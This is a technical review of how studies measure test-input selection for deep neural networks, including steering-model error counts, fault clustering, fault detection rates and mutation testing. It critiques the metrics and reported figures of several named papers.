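Zhang and colleagues' steering counts are averages over eleven error thresholds, from 0 to 25 degrees in steps of 2.5. An image that is 1 degree off exceeds only the zero threshold and adds 1/11 to the count, while one that is 26 degrees off exceeds all eleven and adds 1. The result therefore reflects how large the errors are, and a score of 66.09 does not mean that 66 images were wrong at any particular threshold.

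A score like this has some merit, because large errors matter more. But the zero threshold is not useful. Practically every output exceeds it, so it adds 125/11, or 11.4, to every method's score regardless of what the method selected. Without it, random selection would score about 29.6 and neuron coverage 60.2, and the ratio between them would rise from 1.7 to 2.0. The highest thresholds are also odd. The strongest label under the usual convention is 25 degrees, so an error above 25 means that the driver and the model steered in opposite directions, or that the model's output was outside the range.

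Averaging also hides the differences a tester would most want to see, since one metric may be best at finding errors just above 2.5 degrees and another at finding errors above 20. Publishing the eleven counts separately would show these differences with no extra work.

For the same models, the study defines accuracy as 1 minus RMSE. Epoch's accuracy of 98.41 percent is close to the 98.68 percent of LeNet-5, one of the digit networks, but the two figures measure different things. LeNet-5 got 132 of 10,000 digits wrong. Epoch's figure doesn't measure how many images it got wrong, and it depends on the unit of the labels. Its RMSE of 0.0159 on a scale from -1 to 1 becomes 0.4 when the labels are in degrees, which lowers its accuracy to 60 percent. A model with an RMSE of 2 degrees would have an accuracy of minus 100 percent.

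Steering accuracy also looks high because most roads are fairly straight. A model that always steers straight ahead has an RMSE equal to the root mean square of the steering labels. If that value were 0.1, the model would have an accuracy of 90 percent, calculated as 1 − RMSE, even though it ignores the camera.

The accuracy figures and the misprediction counts don't seem to fit together either. If Epoch's RMSE is 0.0159, its typical error is 0.4 degrees under the usual convention, or 0.9 degrees if the labels are radians. But an average of 27.3 mispredictions in 125 randomly chosen images means that the error on each image exceeded 2.4 of the eleven thresholds on average, which requires a mean error of at least 3.5 degrees. The numbers would be compatible if the study had subtracted the mean squared error without taking the root and had converted the labels from radians, but this is a guess.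 Such a mistake would not change the rankings, but it would invalidate any statement about how accurate these steering models are.

### Twenty images a second

At 50 km/h, the car in the Udacity test drive moves only 70 centimetres between images, so a model that fails on one image will usually fail on the next few dozen.

One simple correction is to count an unbroken run of mispredicted images as one failure. A metric that selects 60 mispredicted images from a single bend then scores 1, and a metric that selects one from each of 12 bends scores 12. Clustering similar mispredictions is meant to solve the same problem, and it can also group failures from different parts of the drive.

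A tester could instead thin out the pool before selection. Keeping one image per second leaves 281 of the 5,614 test images, and a budget of 200 would take more than two thirds of those. That leaves little choice about which images to select, which suggests that the dataset is too small for the experiments researchers run on it.

The similarity between neighbouring images also weakens the statistics. Zhang and colleagues base their significance tests on the results for the four budgets, but all four sets of images come from the same few minutes of road, and a metric that ranks images one by one includes its first 50 choices in its first 200. These results are much weaker evidence than results from four separate drives, and a significant difference between two metrics may not hold on another road.

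Retraining experiments have a related problem. Zhang and colleagues remove the images selected for retraining from the test set, but with video, a nearly identical frame from a twentieth of a second later is still there. A gain on that frame shows only that the model has memorized that bend in the road. Using each stretch of road for either retraining or testing, but not both, would measure improvement more accurately.

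A single test input is hard to define for steering models that use several consecutive images. Rambo uses the differences among three consecutive images, and Chauffeur uses features from the previous 100, or five seconds of driving. Two successive inputs to Chauffeur share 99 of their 100 images. Testers who use a metric to select inputs for such a model have to select clips rather than single images, and decide how much two clips can overlap before they count as the same test.

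### Checking consistency instead of correctness

When the right answer is unknown, a tester can still check whether a program's outputs for related inputs are consistent. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how those outputs should relate. For example, a program that computes sines must give the same result for *x* and for 180 degrees minus *x*, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct value. For driving models, the usual relation is that the steering angle should stay about the same when only the weather or the light changes.

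*DeepTest* applies this idea to altered images. It takes a real image from the Udacity drive and blurs, shifts, scales, shears or rotates it, changes its brightness or contrast, or adds rain or fog with Photoshop filters. Seven of these changes, at ten strengths each, turned 1,000 images into 70,000. Nobody has to label the new images, because each one takes its expected answer from the original.

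Demanding exactly the same angle would produce a flood of false alarms, since almost any change to the pixels moves the output a little. A very loose rule would miss real errors. The compromise in *DeepTest* accepts an output as long as

(label − output on the altered image)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original images and λ is a number that the tester chooses. A less accurate model therefore gets more room for error. This is convenient for limiting false alarms and strange as a safety requirement.

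The rule also depends on labels, because it uses the driver's label for the original image. Suppose the label is 0 degrees and the model outputs 8 degrees both with and without rain. The rule may report an error, although the rain did not change the output. A version without labels would compare the two outputs with each other, so it would report no error for this model or any other that makes the same mistake in all weather.

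The size of the tolerance is also uncertain. *DeepTest* lists Chauffeur's published error as an MSE of 0.06, but Ul Haq and colleagues give it as an RMSE of 0.058. If 0.06 is the MSE, then λ = 1 allows a deviation of √0.06, or 0.245, which is 6.1 degrees under the usual convention. If it is the RMSE, the allowed deviation is only 0.06, or 1.5 degrees.

Tian and colleagues reported thousands of erroneous behaviours in three models that placed highly in the Udacity competition. As evidence that these were real errors, they reported a mean squared error of 0.41 on the altered images that broke the rule, compared with 0.035 on the originals. This comparison is partly circular, because the rule selects images whose predictions are far from the label. The total also counts many versions of the same scene, so one original that a model handles badly can add dozens of errors.

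Some false alarms occur because changing the image also changes the correct output. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this for large rotations, such as 30 degrees. Sideways shifts may have the same problem. A camera sees a shifted road when the car is off the centre of its lane, and a good model should then steer back, so a model that changes its output for a shifted image may be correct.

To reduce these false alarms, *DeepTest* keeps a change at a given strength only if the model's MSE over all the altered images stays close to its MSE on the originals. This removes the 30-degree rotations, but it would also remove a fog setting that the model handles badly in nearly every image. The filter doesn't distinguish an unfair test from a condition that the model handles badly throughout. The remaining errors are mostly occasional ones under conditions that the model generally handles well, so a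 tester should check the rejected conditions by hand before ignoring them.

### Many errors in one image

Perception networks output classes, with many predictions for each image. An object detector draws a box around each object and names it. In a single image, it can miss a pedestrian, report one who isn't there, call a van a bus and put a box in the wrong place. Before counting errors, the tester needs a rule for matching the predicted boxes to the labelled objects.

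Selection metrics choose whole images, so the tester must also combine these errors into one result per image. If a single error is enough to fail an image, nearly every crowded street will fail. Crowded streets will also contribute most of the errors if the score is the total number of errors. A metric that prefers crowded scenes would therefore score well under either rule. Its selections would also cost more to label because crowded images take longer, but a budget of 100 images doesn't account for that.

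The usual measure of how well a predicted region fits the label is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. If the network marks 900 pixels as vehicle, the label marks 1,000, and 800 pixels are in both, the IoU is 800/1,100, or 0.73. Whether this counts as an error again depends on the threshold, since the prediction would pass at 0.7 but fail at 0.8.

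Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, studied a segmentation network that Hyundai had trained to recognise lanes, road markings, vehicles and the road surface. They calculated one intersection over union (IoU) score for each class in each image, using all the pixels of that class together. The network's output for an image can therefore be right for the road and wrong for vehicles. On the advice of Hyundai's engineers, they called a class in an image problematic when its IoU was below a threshold, and tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9.

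Pooling makes the score easy to calculate but can hide a serious error. If the network perfectly marks a truck that fills 9,000 pixels but completely misses a distant motorcycle of 300 pixels, the IoU for vehicles is 9,000/9,300, or 0.97. That passes at every threshold used, even though a planner that relied on this output would not account for the motorcycle.

Labelling images for segmentation is expensive, unlike labelling for steering. Kim and colleagues estimated from Google's public prices that segmenting one second of video (24 images) by hand would cost roughly $300 to $600, with three people working on each image. At those rates, segmenting the Udacity test images would cost about $70,000 to $145,000.

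They proposed skipping the images with the lowest surprise and accepting the network's output for them as correct. They measured surprise for individual pixels, using the network's internal features from just before it assigns a class, and averaged it over a sample of pixels from each class. The likelihood-based version was too slow, at 249 pixels a second, so they replaced it with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a new set of features is from the average of the training data, allowing for how much the training data vary in that direction. This version processed 54,980 pixels a second and gave almost the same ranking.

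More surprising images generally had lower IoUs. The rank correlation was -0.72 for the road surface, -0.61 for road markings, -0.56 for vehicles and -0.46 for lanes. (A value of -1 would mean that ordering the images from least to most surprising also ordered them from highest to lowest IoU.) The most surprising images tended to show complicated shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night.

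With a threshold of 0.5, the researchers could skip up to half of the labelling, and fewer than 5 percent of the skipped images were problematic for vehicles, lanes or road markings. At stricter thresholds the share was higher. Vehicles appeared in 972 test images, so skipping half of those would mean accepting up to about 24 bad segmentations unseen. The researchers don't report how many of the skipped images would have been problematic if they had skipped images at random. If only 8 percent of all images were problematic, then 8 percent of randomly skipped images would be too, and the benefit of measuring surprise would be fairly small.

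The retraining results give another reason to ask for that baseline. The researchers added 1,675, 3,375 or 5,025 images with vehicles to a training set of 16,750, choosing images with high surprise, low surprise or at random. The IoU for vehicle bodies rose from 0.383 to between 0.425 and 0.442. High-surprise images were best for the smallest addition, low-surprise images for the middle one and random images for the largest, but for each size the three scores were within about 0.015 of each other. With a single training run for each combination, differences that small could easily be chance. Adding images with vehicles clearly helped, but the results show no clear effect of how the images were chosen.

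## Counting distinct faults instead of failed inputs

When Zhang and colleagues tested the surprise metric DSA on film reviews, it selected almost only mispredicted reviews, but many of the mispredictions were similar. For one model, DSA's selections of 125 reviews contained 123 mispredictions on average, compared with 21 for random selection. When the researchers grouped similar mispredictions, DSA's formed an average of two groups, while those from random selection formed four. A developer reviewing DSA's selection would mostly see the same two kinds of mistake.

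Each group stands for one fault, so the count's accuracy depends on the grouping. *DeepGD* and several later studies use a grouping procedure that Aghababaeyan and colleagues developed for image classifiers in 2021.

### From failed images to clusters

The researchers first run the trained model on its test and training images and keep every image it gets wrong. They include the training images because clustering works better with more failures. For LeNet-5, a small digit network, they collected 1,215 failures from the test set and 8,055 from the training set. Digit networks normally make far fewer errors, but this one was only 88 percent accurate. Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who use the same models in *DeepGD*, explain that they deliberately left some of them slightly undertrained so there would be room for improvement.

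They then describe each failed image by 512 numbers from VGG-16, a network already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. These numbers, called features, capture properties such as shape and colour. They add two more numbers for the correct class and the class the model predicted. A 4 that the model mistook for a 9 therefore has a different description from a 4 mistaken for a 7, even if the two images look alike.

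With 514 numbers per image, the failures are spread so thinly that a clustering algorithm has trouble finding boundaries between groups. The researchers therefore use UMAP, a method designed to represent each image with fewer numbers while keeping similar images close together.

The last step is HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions separated by sparse ones. It does not require the number of clusters in advance, and the clusters can have any shape. It labels points in the sparse regions as noise and assigns them to no cluster. Each cluster counts as one fault, and a test set reveals that fault if it contains at least one image from the cluster.

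For LeNet-5, this produced 85 faults, or about 14 failed test images per fault. Across six combinations of dataset and network, the number of faults ranged from 85 to 187.

### Fault detection rate and its two meanings

In *DeepGD*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues turn these counts into a fault detection rate (FDR). For a selected test set *S*,

FDR(S) = |F_S| / min(|S|, |F|)

where |F_S| is the number of faults that the selection reveals, |S| is the number of selected inputs and |F| is the number of faults that the whole dataset reveals. The denominator is the smaller of the two because a selection can't reveal more faults than it has images, or more than the dataset contains.

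Suppose the failures in a pool of driving images come from 12 faults and the budget is 100 images. Method A selects 60 mispredicted images that represent three faults, so its FDR is 3/12, or 25 percent. Method B selects 30 mispredicted images, but they represent nine faults, so its FDR is 75 percent. With a budget of 10 images, the denominator would be 10, and a method that revealed four faults would score 40 percent.

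FDR can fall even as a method finds more faults, because the denominator changes with the budget. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) uses the same formula and reports that its method had an FDR of 0.75 on CIFAR-10 with 100 images and 0.57 with 300. There were 319 faults in total, more than either budget, so the method found 75 faults with 100 images and about 171 with 300. FDR is useful for comparing methods at the same budget, but a curve of FDR against budget is easy to misread.

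*Neuron Sensitivity-Guided Test Case Selection* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2024) instead defines the fault detection rate as the share of selected inputs that the model misclassifies. By this definition, Method A would score 60 percent and Method B 30 percent, which reverses their ranking.

Huang and colleagues' method, NSS, scores an image by how much slight alterations to it, such as rotation or blur, change the outputs of the network's neurons. When they used it to select 5 percent of an MNIST pool for LeNet-1, they reported a rate of 81.8 percent, compared with 61.8 percent for the best earlier method. This means about four in five selected images were mispredictions, but the rate does not measure how many faults those images represent. In one of their comparisons, random selection scored 21.3 percent at all four budgets, as expected if the rate is the share of mispredictions among the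 selected images.

*DeepGD* scored 42 percent on MNIST with the same type of network and a budget of 100 images. This score isn't comparable with the NSS score, which is about twice as high, because the two percentages measure different things on different pools of images.

### Checking whether a cluster is a fault

Aghababaeyan and colleagues judge their clusters with two standard scores, both on a scale from -1 to 1. An image's silhouette score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, where *a* is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. An image with *a* = 2 and *b* = 5 scores 0.6. Density-based clustering validation (DBCV) is higher when clusters are dense and the regions between them are sparse. The six sets of clusters had silhouette scores from 0.64 to 0.75 and DBCV scores from 0.53 to 0.74.

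These scores are fairly good, partly because the researchers tried several settings and kept the ones that scored best. The scores also measure only how well separated the clusters are, and a network can fail on two well-separated groups of images for the same reason.

The researchers also drew heat maps, with one row for each image in a cluster, one column for each feature and a colour for each value. In a good cluster, the rows look alike, so the colours form vertical stripes. Most of the final clusters had these stripes. This confirms that the algorithm grouped similar images, as it was designed to, but it doesn't show that the similarity caused the errors.

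Retraining is a better test. The researchers took one cluster at a time, added 85 percent of its images to the original training set, retrained the model and tested it on the remaining 15 percent. They did this for the ten largest clusters of two CIFAR-10 networks, five times per cluster. The original models had misclassified all of these images, so their accuracy started at zero.

For ResNet20, accuracy rose to 69 percent on the cluster used for retraining and to about 30 percent on the others. For the other network, the paper reports averages of 66.6 and 27.7 percent, although the ten values behind the first figure average 64.6. The large difference between the retraining cluster and the others in both networks is good evidence that images in a cluster share something that affects the model's predictions.

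The evidence that different clusters are different faults is weaker. In the second network, accuracy on the other clusters was between 27.1 and 28.6 percent, whichever cluster the researchers had added. This suggests that much of the gain came from retraining itself, which changes borderline predictions even without new images. Retraining once with no added failures would measure that part of the gain.

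The average over all other clusters could also hide two clusters that share a cause. If retraining on one cluster fixed 65 percent of the inputs in a neighbouring one, the two would probably represent a single fault, but that result would barely change an average over more than 180 clusters. A table of results for each pair of clusters would reveal such cases. Even then, nobody would know the true causes, which is why other researchers have planted faults with known causes to test clustering methods.

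### How much the settings matter

Zhang and colleagues tried different clustering methods on their text and Android data and measured the quality of the clusters by averaging their silhouette and DBCV scores. This average varied widely. For film reviews, it was 0.92 with features from the language model RoBERTa but only 0.11 with features from BERT, a closely related model. For Android apps, replacing UMAP with principal component analysis, an older way to compress data, lowered it from 0.87 to -0.21. Replacing the clustering algorithm DBSCAN with HDBSCAN, which Aghababaeyan and colleagues use, lowered it from 0.87 to 0.44.

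A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the clusters match distinct faults better. UMAP tends to pull similar points into tight groups, so if cluster quality was measured after compression, UMAP may have created some of the separation that the scores measure. It would be more convincing to rank the selection methods with several reasonable feature extractors and settings, and check whether the same method ranks first each time.

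Noise points, the failures that belong to no cluster, also affect the count. Aghababaeyan and colleagues deleted them all and describe the number of clusters as a minimum number of faults. The deleted images made up between 3 and 9 percent of each model's test failures, but a failure that resembles no other may well have its own cause. For the model that reads house numbers, the researchers deleted 213 failures and counted 147 clusters. Counting each deleted image as a separate fault would raise the total to 360.

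These isolated failures could be among the most important for driving. For example, a model may fail when low sun reflects off a wet road, but the test set may contain only one such image. A method would get no credit for finding that image, but it would get credit for finding one more type of ordinary bend.

### DeepGD and the problem of shared features

*DeepGD* selects images that the network is likely to mispredict and that differ from one another. Aghababaeyan and colleagues measure the likelihood of misprediction with the average DeepGini score and the differences between images with geometric diversity. To calculate geometric diversity, they represent each image as a vector of VGG-16 features and take the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. Two vectors that point in nearly the same direction span almost no area, so near-duplicates lower the diversity score.

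A genetic algorithm then searches for a good set. It starts with 700 random sets, combines and alters the better ones over 300 generations, and ends with a range of sets that balance uncertainty and diversity differently. *DeepGD* uses the set closest to the best values found for both.

The table shows FDR in percent for a budget of 100 images.

| Dataset and network | Estimated faults | Random | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | DSA | DeepGini | *DeepGD* |
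|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 187 | 14 | 21 | 35 | 54 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 177 | 11 | 10 | 37 | 56 | 57 |
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 137 | 12 | 15 | 23 | 28 | 42 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 85 | 13 | 13 | 33 | 34 | 40 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 141 | 10 | 18 | 34 | 39 | 39 |
| House numbers, LeNet-5 | 147 | 11 | 4 | 19 | 43 | 47 |

*DeepGD* had the highest FDR, or tied for it, in all six rows. It averaged 47 percent, compared with 42 for DeepGini alone and 12 for random selection. Most of the improvement over random selection therefore comes from finding mispredictions, and diversity adds about 5 points.

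Those 5 points could partly result from a circular evaluation. *DeepGD* spreads its selection across the space of VGG-16 features, and the fault clusters are regions of a compressed version of the same space. Images spread across that space will tend to fall in more clusters, whether or not the clusters correspond to real causes.

In a related check, Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021) clustered entire test sets, including the correctly classified images, and tested whether random samples that covered more of these clusters also covered more fault clusters. They found no significant positive correlation in any of eight comparisons, so a sample of more varied images does not automatically score higher. This is reassuring but a little puzzling, because geometric diversity measures variety in the same features, and it did correlate with the number of faults, with coefficients between 0.25 and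 0.39 for four of the models. Repeating the check with a feature extractor other than VGG-16 would have tested the circularity directly, but they did not do this.

The retraining results are better evidence for *DeepGD* because they don't depend on clusters. The researchers retrained each model with 300 selected images, then tested it on rotated, blurred and otherwise altered images. *DeepGD* produced the largest gain for all six models, although its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.07 to 2.7 percentage points.

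The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is less favourable to diversity. They formed their image clusters with ResNet-50, a different feature extractor, and tested geometric diversity alone, without DeepGini. Across all 30 settings, geometric diversity revealed an average of 3.95 clusters, compared with 4.01 for random selection. This doesn't support the idea that diversity alone finds more faults, but it doesn't refute *DeepGD*, which also selects for uncertainty.

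### CAFD and very large numbers of faults

CAFD instead learns from a model's past mistakes to predict whether the model will get an image wrong. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues train a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the model's outputs, an uncertainty score and a measure of whether the most similar training images support the model's prediction. They also use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find ten concepts that describe each image. For each concept, they calculate what share of the training images with that concept the tested model mispredicted. If it mispredicted 30 of the 200 training images that matched "snow", the concept would score 0.15.

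The evaluation of CAFD used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with 319, 690 and 5,801 estimated faults respectively. CAFD had the highest FDR on all three datasets at all six budgets, from 1 to 12 percent of the test set. At 1 percent, it scored 0.75, 0.78 and 0.81, while the best alternatives scored 0.68, 0.68 and 0.76.

The paper describes these differences as improvements of 22, 31 and 21 percent. A footnote defines improvement as how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score CAFD closes. On CIFAR-100, the increase from 0.68 to 0.78 closes 0.10 of the remaining 0.32, or 31 percent. In percentage points, CAFD's lead ranged from 1 to 10 and averaged about 5.

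With so many clusters, FDR depends heavily on finding mispredictions and much less on their variety. If a method selected 100 mispredicted CIFAR-10 images with no attempt at variety, and they fell at random into 319 equally large clusters, they would cover about 86 faults, more than the 75 that CAFD found. In a short drive with a dozen faults, a method could easily use its whole budget on one or two. Results on ImageNet are therefore weak evidence of how well a method avoids repetition in driving data.

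CAFD is less exposed to the circularity problem than *DeepGD* because it doesn't spread its selection across VGG-16 features. But the two studies don't show which method finds more faults, because Abbasishahkoo and colleagues excluded *DeepGD* from their comparison after an earlier study found it too slow for ImageNet. They also left out random selection. Two of the three also worked on *DeepGD*, so an evaluation by another group would be valuable. Neither method was tested on driving data, and both need class probabilities, so they can't run unchanged on a steering model.

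### Clusters of driving images

Zhang and colleagues counted clusters in the Udacity images using ResNet-50, UMAP and DBSCAN, a combination that an earlier study had recommended for images. The combination's average quality score was 0.47 for Udacity and 0.69 for MNIST, so the driving clusters are noticeably less distinct.

They repeated the retraining test with three randomly chosen clusters from each dataset. On Udacity, accuracy improved by 75, 99 and 88 percentage points on the clusters used for retraining, an average of 87, and by 19 points on the other clusters. On MNIST, the averages were 67 and 21. Surprisingly, the less distinct clusters did better on this test, probably because near-identical video frames ended up among both the retraining and the held-out images.

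It is also unclear what accuracy means here. On the study's usual measure for steering models, 1 − RMSE, a gain of 99 points would require the error to fall by almost half the full steering range. The researchers probably counted images within some error threshold. With that threshold unknown and only three clusters, the 87 percent figure is weak support for treating every Udacity cluster as a separate fault.

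The table shows the average number of clusters that four of the methods revealed.

| Network and test images | Random | Neuron coverage | Geometric diversity | Likelihood-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave2V1, ordinary | 8.7 | 13.8 | 9.5 | 11.6 |
| Dave2V2, ordinary | 8.8 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.2 |
| Dave2V3, ordinary | 7.9 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Epoch, ordinary | 5.9 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Epoch, half corrupted | 0.5 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
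| Epoch, half adversarial | 10.9 | 22.0 | 10.7 | 10.2 |
| Epoch, more sharp turns | 11.2 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Epoch, half from another driving dataset | 6.2 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Average | 7.5 | 11.9 | 7.3 | 8.1 |

In the setting with more sharp turns, which the study calls label shift, counting clusters instead of mispredictions changes the ranking. Neuron coverage found 61.5 mispredictions and random selection found 47.6, but random selection revealed more clusters than any of the other nine methods (11.16, against 10.64 for neuron coverage). This would happen if neuron coverage repeatedly selected similar images of the same turns. The two differ by only about half a cluster, so it is safer to say that neuron coverage lost its advantage than that random selection was better.

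These averages cover the same eleven error thresholds as the misprediction counts, including the unhelpful threshold of zero. At zero, the clusters reflect only the different kinds of scenery in the drive, so a method can score well by selecting varied images even if the model steers almost perfectly on all of them.

### Impossible numbers in the results

Some of the cluster counts in the paper can't be correct. On the half-corrupted Udacity images, the DeepReduce method averages -0.75 clusters. This may be because DBSCAN numbers clusters from 0 and labels noise as -1, so a program that counts clusters from these labels can easily be off by one when there is no noise or no cluster.

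All ten cluster counts in that setting are also multiples of one twelfth, apart from rounding. Averages over four budgets and eleven thresholds would rarely produce this pattern, so the averages there may cover fewer thresholds than in the other settings.

The other datasets also contain errors. For one Android model, nine of the 15 methods have more clusters than mispredictions, although every cluster should contain at least one misprediction. One of the nine found no mispredictions but has 5.25 clusters. Two film-review test sets have the same cluster counts for all 15 methods but different misprediction counts, probably because someone copied one row into the other by mistake.

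Another pattern suggests a problem with the clustering procedure. One method found an average of 3.25 mispredictions but no clusters on a set of digits, and another found four mispredictions but no clusters on a set of Android apps. If the researchers had formed the clusters in advance from all the failures, most failures would belong to a cluster. Either DBSCAN discarded a large share of the failures as noise, or the researchers ran it separately on each small selection.

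Clustering each method's selected images separately would favour repetition, which counting clusters was supposed to penalise. If a method selected one image from each of ten faults, DBSCAN could discard the ten isolated points as noise, and the method might score zero. A method that selected ten groups of near-identical frames would score ten.

The results can still support a broad comparison. Without the corrupted setting, neuron coverage averages 12.5 clusters on the driving data and random selection averages 8.5, so neuron coverage's overall advantage does not depend on the negative number. But an error of one cluster would be larger than the difference under label shift. Future studies could avoid most of these problems by clustering all the failures once, before any method selects inputs, and publishing which cluster each failed image belongs to or whether it was left as noise.

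## Planting known faults to check a method against the truth

A researcher who plants a fault knows what it is and can check whether a method finds it, whereas clustering only estimates a model's faults. Some researchers change the training data, the training program or the finished model, which is called mutation. Others alter the input images in a known way, such as by darkening them, or simulate a broken sensor or computer chip while the car drives.

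### What it takes to kill a mutant

Mutation testing comes from ordinary software. A tool creates a mutant by making a small change to a copy of a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus. A test kills the mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original program's. Tests that kill few mutants would probably miss real mistakes. *DeepMutation* (2018) adapted the idea to DNNs. Some of its operators, or rules for making a change, alter the training data or training program, and others alter the trained model.

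Comparing single outputs is unreliable for DNNs because training is partly random. Two copies of a network trained on the same data will disagree on some images, so a mutant's output may differ from the original's even if the planted change had no effect. *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) therefore trains the original and the mutant 20 times each and compares the two sets of accuracies on the test set. The test set kills the mutant if the difference is statistically significant (p below 0.05) and Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation across training runs, is at least 0.5.

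Suppose 20 trained copies of the original average 98.0 percent, 20 of the mutant average 97.8 percent, and the standard deviation between copies is 0.3 points. Then d is 0.67 and an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the test set kills the mutant. If the mutant averaged 97.9 percent, d would be 0.33 and the mutant would survive. With 20 copies of each model, the t-test is significant only if d is at least about 0.64, so the limit of 0.5 matters only to testers who train more than about 30 copies of each.

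Humbatova and colleagues also define a killing probability for each input, which is the share of paired training runs in which the original model gets the input right and the mutant gets it wrong. If this happens in 7 of 20 pairs, the input's killing probability is 0.35. For a steering model, "right" means that the error is below a chosen threshold, so researchers who use mutation must still decide how many degrees count as an error.

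### DeepCrime and the surveys of real faults

The operators in DeepCrime come from three surveys of real faults in deep learning programs. The surveys took much of their material from Stack Overflow posts and GitHub bug reports, and one also included interviews with developers. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) puts the total at 793 faults. Humbatova and colleagues left out faults that crash the program, since any test would reveal them, and looked for a change that would imitate each of the others. They arrived at 35 operators and implemented 24.

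| What the operators change | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5 | Wrong labels, missing images, added noise |
| Training settings | 4 | A lower learning rate, a different number of passes through the data |
| Activation functions | 3 | Removing the non-linear step from a layer |
| Regularisation, which limits overfitting | 5 | Switching off a different share of neurons during training |
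| Weights | 3 | Different starting weights |
| Loss function | 1 | Training the model to minimise a different error |
| Optimisation | 2 | A different algorithm for updating the weights |
| Validation | 1 | Training without held-out data |

Ten of the eleven unimplemented operators change the network's layers, for example by adding or removing one. Such a change can crash the network or require other changes elsewhere in it.

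The operator that unbalances the training data is probably the most relevant to driving. Steering angles are not classes, so DeepCrime first sorts the labels into three groups: at least one standard deviation to the left, at least one to the right, and everything in between. It then removes data from the groups that are smaller than average, which in most driving data would be the turns. A model trained on the remaining data resembles the invented model that was trained on hardly any shaded bends.

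Many operators have an adjustable strength. Deleting 1 percent of the training data may have no measurable effect, while deleting 99 percent would ruin almost any model. DeepCrime uses a binary search to look for a mutant between these extremes. It first checks that the strongest setting produces a detectable change. It then tries the middle of the range and continues into the weaker half if it detects a change, or the stronger half if it does not.

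The mutation score compares the mutation settings that the test set can detect with those that the training set can detect. Humbatova and colleagues use the training set as the reference because a model is most sensitive to the data it learned from. Suppose the training set detects every mutant trained with more than 5 percent of the data deleted, but the test set detects only those with more than 25 percent deleted. With 99 percent as the upper limit, the score for this deletion operator is (0.99 − 0.25)/(0.99 − 0.05), or 0.79. The overall score is the average across operators.

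DeepCrime checked whether its score responds to the quality of a test set by using deliberately weak test sets. For classifiers, these contained only the inputs that the model classified with a confidence of 1, which leaves out the difficult cases. DeepCrime's score was significantly more sensitive to this change than the score from DeepMutation++, a tool that mutates finished models. This sensitivity is useful, but it doesn't show that test sets with higher scores find more real faults.

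### Predicting the fault detection rate with TEASMA

*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) uses mutants to assess whether an unlabelled test set is good enough to label. It uses the set's mutation score to predict its FDR, here the share of all estimated faults that the set reveals.

Studies use DeepMutation++ because it plants faults without retraining the network. It adds noise to weights, blocks or swaps neurons, or removes, adds or duplicates layers. In a trial on one small digit network, the analysis took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime.

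TEASMA first estimates the model's faults by clustering its mispredicted training images. It then draws random subsets of the training set, 300 of each size, and calculates each subset's mutation score and fault detection rate (FDR). It fits a curve to these pairs to convert mutation scores into FDR for that model. To estimate the FDR of a new test set, a tester then needs only its mutation score, which can be calculated without labels by comparing the mutants' outputs with the original model's.

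How a study counts killed mutants affects its results considerably. For example, suppose the original model correctly classifies four images of the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7, but one mutant gets the first two wrong and another gets all four wrong. If one wrong answer is enough to kill a mutant, both are killed and the score is 2/2, or 1. *DeepMutation* instead counts the classes in which each mutant fails, which are two for the first and three for the second. With ten possible classes for each mutant, the score is 5/20, or 0.25. This score's rank correlation with FDR was at least 0.98 for every model, while the simpler score's correlation ranged from 0.45 to 0.92.

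Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested the method on eight combinations of image classifier and dataset. The typical error (RMSE) of its predictions for random test subsets averaged 0.09, so a predicted FDR of 0.60 would often mean an actual FDR between about 0.5 and 0.7. The linear fit between predicted and actual values had an R² of at least 0.94. Each model needed its own curve, since a mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to an FDR of 0.2 for one network that reads house numbers and 0.8 for one that recognises clothing.

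Part of this success probably comes from the size of the subsets. A larger subset kills more mutants and also reveals more clusters, so the two numbers would rise together even if mutants had little to do with faults. Input distribution coverage, which measures the variety of the images without running the model, also had a rank correlation of at least 0.99 with FDR. The study doesn't compare these metrics with a prediction based only on the number of images, so it's unclear how much the mutants add. They probably add something, since the typical error on new test subsets was 0.18 for input distribution coverage, twice the error for the mutation score.

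TEASMA also doesn't compare its estimates with a known truth, because the "actual" FDR is itself based on clusters. The study therefore shows that one estimate can predict another. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues recommend the mutation score for critical uses such as autonomous driving, but none of their eight experiments involved a driving task. Their preferred score also counts classes, so a tester would have to redefine it for steering angles.

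### Known causes in the images

Researchers can test a clustering method by planting known causes of failure in the images. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) used six DNNs, including one that predicts steering angles and others that detect drowsiness or an unattended child in a car. They generated failures with realistic causes, such as poor lighting or a misconfigured camera. Because they knew the cause of each failure, they could check whether the clustering grouped failing images with the same cause together.

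One study compared 99 combinations of methods for feature extraction, data compression and clustering. The best used a pre-trained network to extract features, UMAP to compress them and DBSCAN to cluster them, the same combination Zhang and colleagues used for the Udacity images.

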